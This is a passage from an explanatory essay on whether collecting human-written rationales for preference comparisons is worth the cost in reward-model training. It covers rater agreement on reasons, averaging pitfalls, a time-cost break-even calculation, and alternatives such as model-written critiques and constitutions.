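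Wang and colleagues also excluded about 7.6% of rationales because they didn't say that one response was better, which the researchers needed for a standard format. Some of these listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses, and others called the two equally good even though the form required a choice. The researchers had left out a tie option to make raters look harder for differences, but a rater who sees no difference then has to justify a preference she doesn't have. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), a study of highlighted reasons for labels, kept a neutral option in its sentiment task to avoid this.

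For their smaller training set, Wang and colleagues also kept only one rationale per pair, picked at random from the raters whose own grade matched the overall one. This left about a quarter of the rationales. A model trained on that set is given a single reason for each choice, always from someone in the majority.

### Agreement on reasons

People who make the same choice may have different reasons for it. Any two of Zaidan and colleagues' four raters agreed on the verdict for 92 to 97% of film reviews. When they agreed, 40 to 80% of the phrases one rater highlighted overlapped with one the other highlighted, depending on the pair. This is a generous measure, because any overlap counted as a match. But the guidelines told raters not to mark everything, so someone who stops after five phrases will miss many of the eleven that a more thorough rater marks, without disagreeing about any of them.

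How a project asks for reasons affects how similar they look. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* points out that for most datasets, raters get the correct label and are asked to support it. In *ER-Test*, the overlap between raters' rationales was 0.78 when they supplied only a rationale, and 0.66 when they also chose the label. Raters may produce more uniform reasons when they justify a given answer than when they have to choose one.

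Research on language inference, the labelling task in e-SNLI, has studied this variation more closely. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduced LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs. At least ten people labelled each pair and explained their own choice. Some chose the same label for different reasons, which would have looked like full agreement if only the labels had been counted.

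A reason that differs from other raters' reasons may also be a mistake. For VariErr (2024), Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected 1,933 explanations of raters' labels for 500 sentence pairs, then had the raters judge whether each explanation, their own or another rater's, supported its label. An unusual explanation that other raters accept probably reflects another way of reading the sentences, while one that its own writer later rejects was probably an error. Nobody appears to have run this second round on rationales for preferences between language model outputs, although it would need little more than showing raters each other's text.

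Averaging hides differences of this kind. Two raters may both prefer the longer, more accurate of two answers, one for its accuracy and the other for its length. But in the earlier calculation with reward functions, when the more accurate answer is shorter, the first rater picks it 95% of the time and the second 5%. A reward model that averages their weights predicts 50%, which is correct for the two raters combined but wrong for each of them individually.

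Adding raters' differing rationales to a single reward model can make matters worse. Given the rationale "it is more accurate", ReCouPLe's equality version pushes every other difference between the two answers, including length, towards zero. Given "it is more detailed", it does the same to accuracy. If the same pair has both rationales, the two penalties work against each feature that could explain the choice. To use such reasons, a model would need to know who gave each one or in what context it applies. Community Alignment keeps each rater's choices separate, so researchers could use existing data to try telling a model who gave each reason.

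Some projects treat an unusual reason as a sign that the judgment may be wrong. McDonnell and colleagues compared the excerpts that five workers had copied from the same page and discarded judgments whose excerpts resembled nobody else's, which raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. But when Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) scaled the task up to about 25,000 judgments in *Crowd vs. Expert*, the same filters lowered accuracy. Relevance judgments can be checked against an official answer, but a comparison of two condolence letters can't. A rater with an unusual reason for preferring one letter may have noticed something the others missed, and this kind of filter would discard her judgment.

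### What the same hours could buy

Whether a rationale is worth writing depends on what else the raters could do with the time. In an invented example, a project has 300 hours of rater time. A comparison takes 2 minutes without a written rationale and 6 minutes with one, so the project can collect 9,000 comparisons without rationales or 3,000 with them.

To break even, each comparison with a rationale has to teach the model as much as three bare ones. One of those three is the comparison itself, so the rationale has to be worth the other two. In general,

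comparisons a rationale must be worth = time to write the rationale / time to make the comparison

The ratio falls as the answers get harder to judge. If writing always takes 4 minutes:

| Time to read and choose | Time with a rationale | Ratio | Comparisons the rationale must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.2 | 0.2 |

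Rationales are easier to justify when the comparison itself takes a long time. A rater who has spent 20 minutes finding out what is wrong with two long programs can write down the reasons with little extra work, so the rationale is worth collecting even if a model learns very little from it. Choosing between two jokes is quick, so a model has to learn a great deal from the rationale to justify the extra work of writing it.

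Experiments give very different estimates of what a rationale is worth. Just and colleagues found a threefold saving, which is exactly the break-even point in the first row, but their rationales took no rater time because a language model wrote them. The HelpSteer2-Preference judge did worse with people's rationales than without them, which suggests they would not be worth collecting even if they were free. Kutlu and colleagues also describe a 2016 study in which asking workers to justify and then reconsider their answers generally improved accuracy on a language task, but spending the same money on more answers improved it further.

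The formula assumes that enough comparisons could teach what the rationale teaches. If every large box is red, though, all 9,000 comparisons fail to show whether size or colour mattered. One sentence might settle it, but one well-chosen comparison might too, at a third of the price, so a rationale should be judged against that. Rationales have the advantage when nobody has thought of the ambiguity beforehand, or when it is hard to produce a pair that isolates it, such as two essays that differ only in tone.

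A project can also ask for reasons only some of the time. If a quarter of the comparisons in the example come with a rationale, each comparison takes 3 minutes on average, so 300 hours are enough for 6,000 comparisons, 1,500 of them with rationales. This may reduce performance only slightly, since ReCouPLe's equality version lost less than 4 points on the colour-swapped picking task when only a quarter of its comparisons had a reason. Zaidan and colleagues similarly suggested in 2007 asking for reasons only in the rarer categories, where a model has the fewest examples.

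### Cheaper sources of reasons

Developers can avoid most of these problems by getting reasons from somewhere other than raters. A language model can write them in bulk. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 gave every answer four ratings with a short rationale for each, about a million in all. MetaRM reduces the number of human critiques needed by learning to predict the reward they would have produced. Showing raters machine-written reasons to save them effort is riskier, because *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that such rationales change how plausible people judge an answer to be. Developers can also write down their own reasons once, as general principles. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a short list of principles. It then uses such principles to choose between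 pairs of answers, and those choices replace human comparisons about harmfulness. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 is much longer and explains the reasoning behind many of its instructions. Writing such a document takes the same effort and money however many outputs a model applies it to, and developers can settle conflicts between principles before training begins. But the reasons in it are the developers' own, so learning them doesn't teach a model why any particular rater or user preferred one answer to another.
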